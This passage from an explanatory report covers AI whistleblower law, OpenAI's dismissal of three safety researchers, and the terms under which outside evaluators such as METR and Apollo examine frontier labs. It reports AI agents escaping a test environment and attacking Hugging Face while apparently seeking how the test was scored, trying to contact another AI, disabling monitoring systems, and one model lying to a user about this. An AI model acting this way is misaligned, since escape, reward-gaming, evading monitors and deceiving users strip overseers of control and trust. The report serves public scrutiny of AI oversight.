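The following month, the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. SEC rules forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation. The complaint alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI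 replied that its policies protected employees' rights to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The SEC was an awkward place to take a complaint about AI safety. It can act on a contract that interferes with its investigations, but a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

### California's law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. That January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

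Any employee can report a suspected breach of the law. An older section of the state's Labor Code already protected employees who told a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 created new legal duties, and employees can report breaches of those too. Developers must now tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An engineer with reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had misled the public about such a risk can therefore tell the state's attorney general, and OpenAI may not lawfully punish them for doing so.

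Fewer people are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", defined in *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI expects this to include most safety staff but thinks courts may have to decide. Companies often hire contractors for red teaming, but the legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

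The danger must also be very large. It has to come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
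- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report. The definition also would not clearly cover a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths one at a time. To know whether the law protects them, employees have to estimate how large a disaster would be before it happens.

A covered employee can take the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. Developers may not use any contract or policy to prevent this, according to the text on FindLaw. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. LawAI points out that the law doesn't expressly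 stop a company from trying to identify someone who reports anonymously, which may be easy if only a small team can use the channel.

The strongest clause sets the burden of proof. An employee who sues must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The stricter standard matters because an employer can nearly always offer some other reason. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee who wins can also receive damages and legal fees.

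### Other laws and the federal bill

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might face retaliation over someone's report. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects some people who go public, for instance if the authorities have not acted in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Member states apply the directive through their own laws and courts, so it offers little protection to someone who works for OpenAI in San Francisco.

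New York's general whistleblower law covers former staff and contractors and has no threshold of 50 deaths. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI says can mean significant harm to one person.

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, with senators from both parties, introduced a bill to do so, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That phrase comes from the whistleblower law for government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

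Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, they could sue and ask for a jury. A winner would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the case into arbitration.

| | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom |
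|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, covered colleague who can investigate |
| California's general law | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Public authorities, manager, colleague who can investigate |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to health or safety | Supervisor, public body |
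| EU directive | Workers in a broad sense, and people connected to them | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Company channel, authorities, sometimes the public |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, manager, colleague who can act |

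The federal bill would have given Kokotajlo only limited protection. It would stop OpenAI from taking someone's equity because they had gone to a regulator or to Congress. But it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not by itself void an agreement never to criticise the company in a newspaper. OpenAI dropped that clause because of bad publicity, and the bill would not prevent another company from adopting a similar one with an exception for reports to regulators or Congress.

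Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups in an undated Senate Judiciary Committee statement, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

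A different federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken state rules. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, as reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

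### The ignored warnings and METR's inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

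Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a New York Times investigation that DT Next reprinted, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw messages containing the warnings, but relied on the employees, who remained anonymous, for the claim that OpenAI added no further security measures.

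OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster". It is uncertain whether more monitoring would have prevented the attack. Still, the employees had identified the right weakness and, as companies usually say they want, told the people who could fix it.

SB 53 might not have protected these employees if OpenAI had punished them. They would have had to be covered employees with reasonable grounds to fear a disaster on the scale the act describes. The federal bill fits their complaint better because it covers a failure to respond to a danger. If they were eligible to use SB 53's anonymous channel and had used it, directors should have seen the warning within three months, but the act does not require directors to do anything about it.

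After the attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, examine some of its internal records. METR's report of 26 August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Outsiders could not have established this from Hugging Face's evidence alone. Much of the evidence came from the agents' chains of thought, the notes that a reasoning model writes to itself while working through a problem.

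OpenAI limited the inquiry. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued internally that METR would not get enough access. These details come from a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR and Redwood called their investigation brief. A month later, a separate group of engineers and researchers reported further behaviour from the same incident, including the agents' attempts to message Anthropic's Claude.

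OpenAI made Korbak the inquiry's technical point of contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as a contractor to help interpret the logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

### The three dismissals

Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on reading models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Over the summer of 2026 they worried that OpenAI was making this harder. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, passes information through some of its layers more than once before it produces any text, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its chain of thought, the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

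In August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Jasmine Wang, another safety researcher, had signed a public letter in July calling for slower AI development. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed it.

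On 1 September the technology site The Information published details of Astra's design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

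Each reports hearing a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was about how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and she says she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

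On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI's leadership to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, carried by KJZZ).

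| | The researchers | OpenAI | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their work, and OpenAI had approved it | They mishandled sensitive information; it had not approved Signal | What the deleted messages contained |
| The leak | None of them shared confidential information; Greenblatt denies being the source | It has not publicly accused any of them of telling The Information | Who the source was |
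| Wang's access to email | An accident that she reported at once | The access itself was not a problem | What she did wrong, in OpenAI's view |
| Motive | The stated grounds were pretexts | It does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Whether their advocacy affected the decision |

Later that month OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but still gave no details in public, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little in public, such as protecting the secret in question or its former employees' privacy, but those reasons don't explain why it would not give the three the details in writing.

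The public statements are weak evidence for either side. As Understanding AI observes, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI would probably deny retaliating whether or not it had. The researchers would also have good reason to deny leaking if they had done it.

OpenAI dismissed three of its most outspoken safety staff on the same day and gave them different reasons, so their suspicion is reasonable. But it had tolerated their criticism for months, and Korbak had even written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. The leak was real, and investigators also questioned other people. Balesni has raised the possibility that the company simply ran a poor investigation when everyone was paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer.

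Two earlier dismissals increased the suspicion. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, and he believes he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a risky product launch. It cited sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. None of these cases proves what happened in another, but in each, outsiders had to choose between a brief official reason and a former employee's denial.

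It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI dismissed any employees who had used Signal with outside contacts but had no history of criticism. If such employees kept their jobs, the company's stated reason would look much weaker, and if they were dismissed too, the claim of retaliation would look much weaker. Only OpenAI has those records, although a court could order it to produce them.

### Would the law protect a disclosure to METR?

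Suppose an OpenAI employee believed the company was hiding evidence about the Hugging Face attack and sent the evidence to METR without permission. SB 53 protects disclosures to listed recipients, and METR is not among them because it is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. The federal bill has the same gap. The EU directive, even where it applies, protects reports to authorities and, under certain conditions, public disclosures, but a private message to a non-profit is neither.

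The Right to Warn letter had asked companies to accept reports to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, a description that fits METR. Legislators had some reason to exclude such organisations, because a government agency has legal duties and answers to the public, while anyone can found a non-profit and a company's rivals might fund one. They could have addressed this by protecting only disclosures to approved evaluators. The current laws protect an employee who takes a technical concern to the attorney general, whose staff may not understand it, but don't protect one who takes it to specialists who would understand it.

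LawAI notes that SB 53 also doesn't protect the evaluators from retaliation for making a report or helping with a government investigation. The federal bill would protect contractors, but only from retaliation by an employer that pays them for their work, so someone METR pays to examine OpenAI would probably have no claim against OpenAI.

The company's permission mattered more to Korbak than any of these laws. OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR, so he could talk to it without a whistleblower's protection, but he needed to know which subjects and channels the assignment covered. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

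The three would have a better legal argument about what they said inside the company. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a serious danger to a manager, and they had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. The act lists a model evading its developer's control among the risks it covers. They would still have to convince a court that they reasonably believed the danger was specific, substantial and serious enough for the act to cover, and OpenAI could reply that a proposal about future designs was too speculative to count.

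If they succeeded, and showed that their warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. It would have to show the judge what each of them had done, as a general reference to a breach of trust would not be enough. Even if some managers had been glad to see the three go, OpenAI could still win by proving a serious breach for which it would have dismissed anyone.

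### Confidentiality and fear

OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in keeping its model designs secret, and an evaluator's staff are an obvious leak risk because the evaluator may work with several developers. Anthropic promised METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, but it also told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Secrecy about Astra's design may even have had some safety value, since Pachocki worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

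OpenAI had also already published the unwelcome finding, that Astra was harder to monitor, in the model's system card. Readers knew about the problem but not how the design caused it. The biosecurity board first recommended a similar approach for the bird flu papers. Investigating who leaked the design was therefore not in itself an attempt to suppress a safety finding.

The disappearing messages are harder to judge. An investigator will naturally suspect someone who deletes conversations with a possible leaker, and the deleted messages might have cleared them. But Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and many people use it for all their conversations. OpenAI said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

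These interests justify rules about what staff may tell outsiders, but they don't require the rules to be vague. Without revealing a design, a company could list the subjects that are off limits, name the approved channels and tell a dismissed employee which rule they had broken. If the rules are unclear, cautious employees will also avoid conversations that the company says it wants.

Korbak says this has already happened, and that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in it, but direct evidence would be hard to get because frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. Current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals, according to a post on thezvi, the blog of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Their silence could reflect fear, loyalty or ordinary discretion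 about colleagues.

OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz welcomed this but pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thinks only an action that required some sacrifice would persuade employees, such as visibly letting outspoken critics keep their jobs and advance.

OpenAI has continued to work with outsiders. In late October it said researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company in a pilot to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. By then METR had hired Greenblatt. OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems during tasks, and in one Astra lied to the user about it. These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI is hiding all its bad news. But evaluators cannot read every log,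 and often need an employee to tell them where to look. Wang said she worried that staff would now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

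## Contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has to sign a contract before it can test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records, and the contract determines what the evaluator may publish. Epoch's agreement over FrontierMath let it publish any score. OpenAI's contracts with safety evaluators in 2025 gave the company more control over publication, although OpenAI and Anthropic both offered some evaluators better terms in late 2026.

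### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts. One lets evaluators use their results in non-commercial research if they submit any publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". Flint Laboratories had much the same power over Betty Dong's thyroid study. The evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract both count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, and that no payment depends on the results. But unlike the University of California's rules for drug companies, the excerpt doesn't limit the company to those two grounds or give it a deadline.

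Another excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover non-commercial research on a version of the model that OpenAI has released. The research exception is of limited use because anyone with an account can study the released version. Evaluators sign these contracts for access the public doesn't have, such as to early versions of a model or versions without safeguards.

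METR completed two reviews for OpenAI under a right of approval in 2025. The first accompanied the release of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had cut: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

The other review concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained it as a malicious user might, then tested its knowledge of biology and cyberattacks to see how dangerous it could become. METR examined this method. OpenAI set the scope and wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own table lists eight as adopted, apparently because METR considered one urgent recommendation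 only partly met.

That recommendation was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it looked at all the evidence together, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share. When discussing this point in its draft, METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to delete the passage because it considers the content of unpublished drafts confidential.

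METR disclosed this as the only material edit and said its conclusions were unchanged. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in a way METR thought relevant to the criteria, but they don't know how. The difference may have been trivial, but it is unfortunate that the only material edit concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met.

These two reviews suggest that OpenAI used its approval power sparingly, but they can't show how that power affected what METR chose to write. An evaluator who knows that the company must approve every sentence has a reason to leave out any that the company would probably reject.

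### Publishing without approval

METR has since published work under better terms, but it still depends on the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies, METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the project. It offered them a "silent exit", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity, and generally disputed a redaction only if it had a fairly strong case. Some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a specific note in the text.

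Anthropic has let METR publish reviews of the company's risk reports. In October 2025 METR saw the unredacted version of one report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. An outside opinion like this is useful to readers, who can't judge the redactions themselves without seeing the removed text.

A later review was much less favourable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI might automate AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic's arrangement with METR therefore allowed at least one clearly unwelcome review to be published.

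The same review also shows that commenting on redactions can miss evidence that a company summarises from the start, because the text has no redaction marks to alert a reader. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that report. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, none of which Anthropic had published in full. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the unpublished details.

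The terms of these contracts did not improve steadily. In a summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, to let OpenAI redact it, and not to disclose the redactions independently, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such arrangements in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match them. Reuters reported in October that both companies had negotiated for significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level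 Access In AI Safety Push* said that Anthropic then became more flexible.

METR made its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
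- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can publicly dispute them.
- In the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and about the same access as an employee.

METR is the only organisation in the highest tier. Six of its staff received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what the company's risk assessment teams have. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

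Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information only if it falls into "narrow, predefined categories", according to a company post quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

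The ban on architecture could matter a great deal. People find GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models because of its design. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR could still measure the effect on monitoring but might be unable to trace the cause. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that overlaps like this one between trade secrecy and safety lead to disputes and redactions.

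The lowest tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. The company lists four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, does not have that freedom to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so there is a strong case for checking its text for hazardous details. But the approval requirement also covers its conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

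### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on AI, which it had signed in September.

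Apollo, which specialises in testing whether AI systems deceive people, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks do not get the models to attempt subversion.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

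Announcing these claims in advance has some of the benefits of registering a drug trial. The public knows that Apollo will try to answer four questions and publish two reports, so it should notice if an answer is missing. Apollo has also promised to list questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them. OpenAI could let Apollo report that it had found attempted subversion and still remove every example.

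Under the most unusual term, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off during part of a training run, Apollo can check the records and publish any gap it finds. If the records are incomplete, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

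There is a reasonable case for this rule, since engineers misremember things and a casual remark in a published report could damage a company unfairly. But the rule is most restrictive when an employee knows something that nobody wrote down. Fear among OpenAI's staff after the three dismissals in October would make this problem worse, because Apollo can't ask for an attestation about something employees were afraid to mention.

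METR's agreement gives it more freedom to choose its questions. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI and METR agreed on the run, but METR can decide what to examine first and how to search for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. They also had a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

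Goodfire, by contrast, studies what happens inside AI models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, but it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that a developer might buy has more to lose from a critical report than a non-profit does.

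Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He was still glad the assessments were happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them.

The table compares four arrangements. The next part covers the November report on Anthropic, which METR prepared under separate terms from its embedded work.

| | METR's gpt-oss review (2025) | METR's November report on Anthropic (2026) | METR embedded at Anthropic (2026) | Apollo embedded at OpenAI (2026) |
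|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Draft paper, description of training data, test transcripts | Scores of unreleased models, training and computing data, staff time | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI set the scope | Anthropic invited METR to study the pace of its research | METR makes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Four claims announced in advance |
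| Veto | OpenAI had to approve the text | None over METR's main conclusions | None | Apollo cannot publish staff information that nobody has confirmed |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidentiality and accuracy | Any non-public information | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing redactions | METR disclosed the one material edit | METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material | METR can describe them and say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions |
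| Staff conversations | Meeting with researchers, under a non-disclosure agreement | About 15 interviews, excluding especially sensitive topics | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Publishable only with OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |
| Payment | None | None | None | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment that does not depend on results |

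According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but companies have given it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Donors cover its other costs. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (METR's *Updates*). A company therefore can't put METR out of business by refusing to pay it, but it could still refuse access to its models, which donations can't replace.

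### The November report on Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its AI research. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has time to prepare. METR published its findings on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the three tiers.

The report followed older terms, which were much less generous than those of the highest tier. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk.

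METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also removed a detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

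METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration and put the share at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

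### What readers could check

The most important evidence left in the public version was a set of benchmark scores, which Anthropic combines into a single index. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders also lack access to part of this evidence, because the figure includes unreleased models. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had reported a figure of 1.7 without them.

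Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

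The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the benchmark scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on the scores, which were just the part Anthropic had not redacted. Both arguments appear in Rodriguez's article *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, which is based on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

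Readers can't settle this disagreement from the public report. METR, which had seen Anthropic's figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders have not seen the figures, because Anthropic treats information about computing power as commercially sensitive, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on that decision. Suppose a reader looks at the benchmark scores and finds Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2 equally likely. METR then reports that evidence it cannot show supports the higher figure. If the reader thinks METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when Ord is right, the probability of the higher figure rises to

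0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

Another reader thinks METR would have reached the same conclusion 80% of the time if that conclusion was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong. For that reader, the probability that the conclusion is right rises only to 57%. The two readers may disagree only about METR's judgement. Their opinions of METR would matter much less if they could both see the evidence.

There are some reasons to agree with the more trusting reader. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they don't seem to have just found what they were looking for. METR also repeated the benchmark analysis with different methods and sets of models, and nearly always found that progress had roughly doubled. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested part of the argument with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the results convinced him.

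METR's staff disagreed about what they had seen, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence into an overall picture. Publishing the evidence might not have resolved the question, but other specialists could have tried. METR wrote that the report did not achieve "transparency about evidence" and left the public relying on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

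### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

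The safety reason is serious, and it resembles the biosecurity board's original advice on the bird flu papers, which was to publish the alarming conclusion and withhold the methods. If METR is right about the danger, detailed instructions for speeding up AI research could increase it. But the commercial reason would justify the same redactions, so readers of the public version can't tell which reason mattered more. METR's staff could have helped by saying, for each redaction, whether publication would be hazardous. The new terms for embedded work expressly allow them to give such an opinion.

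Anthropic's interest in the conclusion was mixed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is progressing twice as fast as before. But the same finding was awkward because Anthropic's safety policy committed it to stronger security and internal monitoring if AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR's analysis of the company's private figures gave 1.97. This is so close to the threshold, and the interval around the benchmark estimate is so wide, that the figures alone could not show whether Anthropic had reached it.

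According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the line. That statement is stronger evidence than a company blog post because American law makes companies liable to investors for false statements in such filings. Anthropic said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do about them. METR's freedom to publish allowed it to disclose the finding, but not to make Anthropic act on it.

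### The comparison with bank examiners

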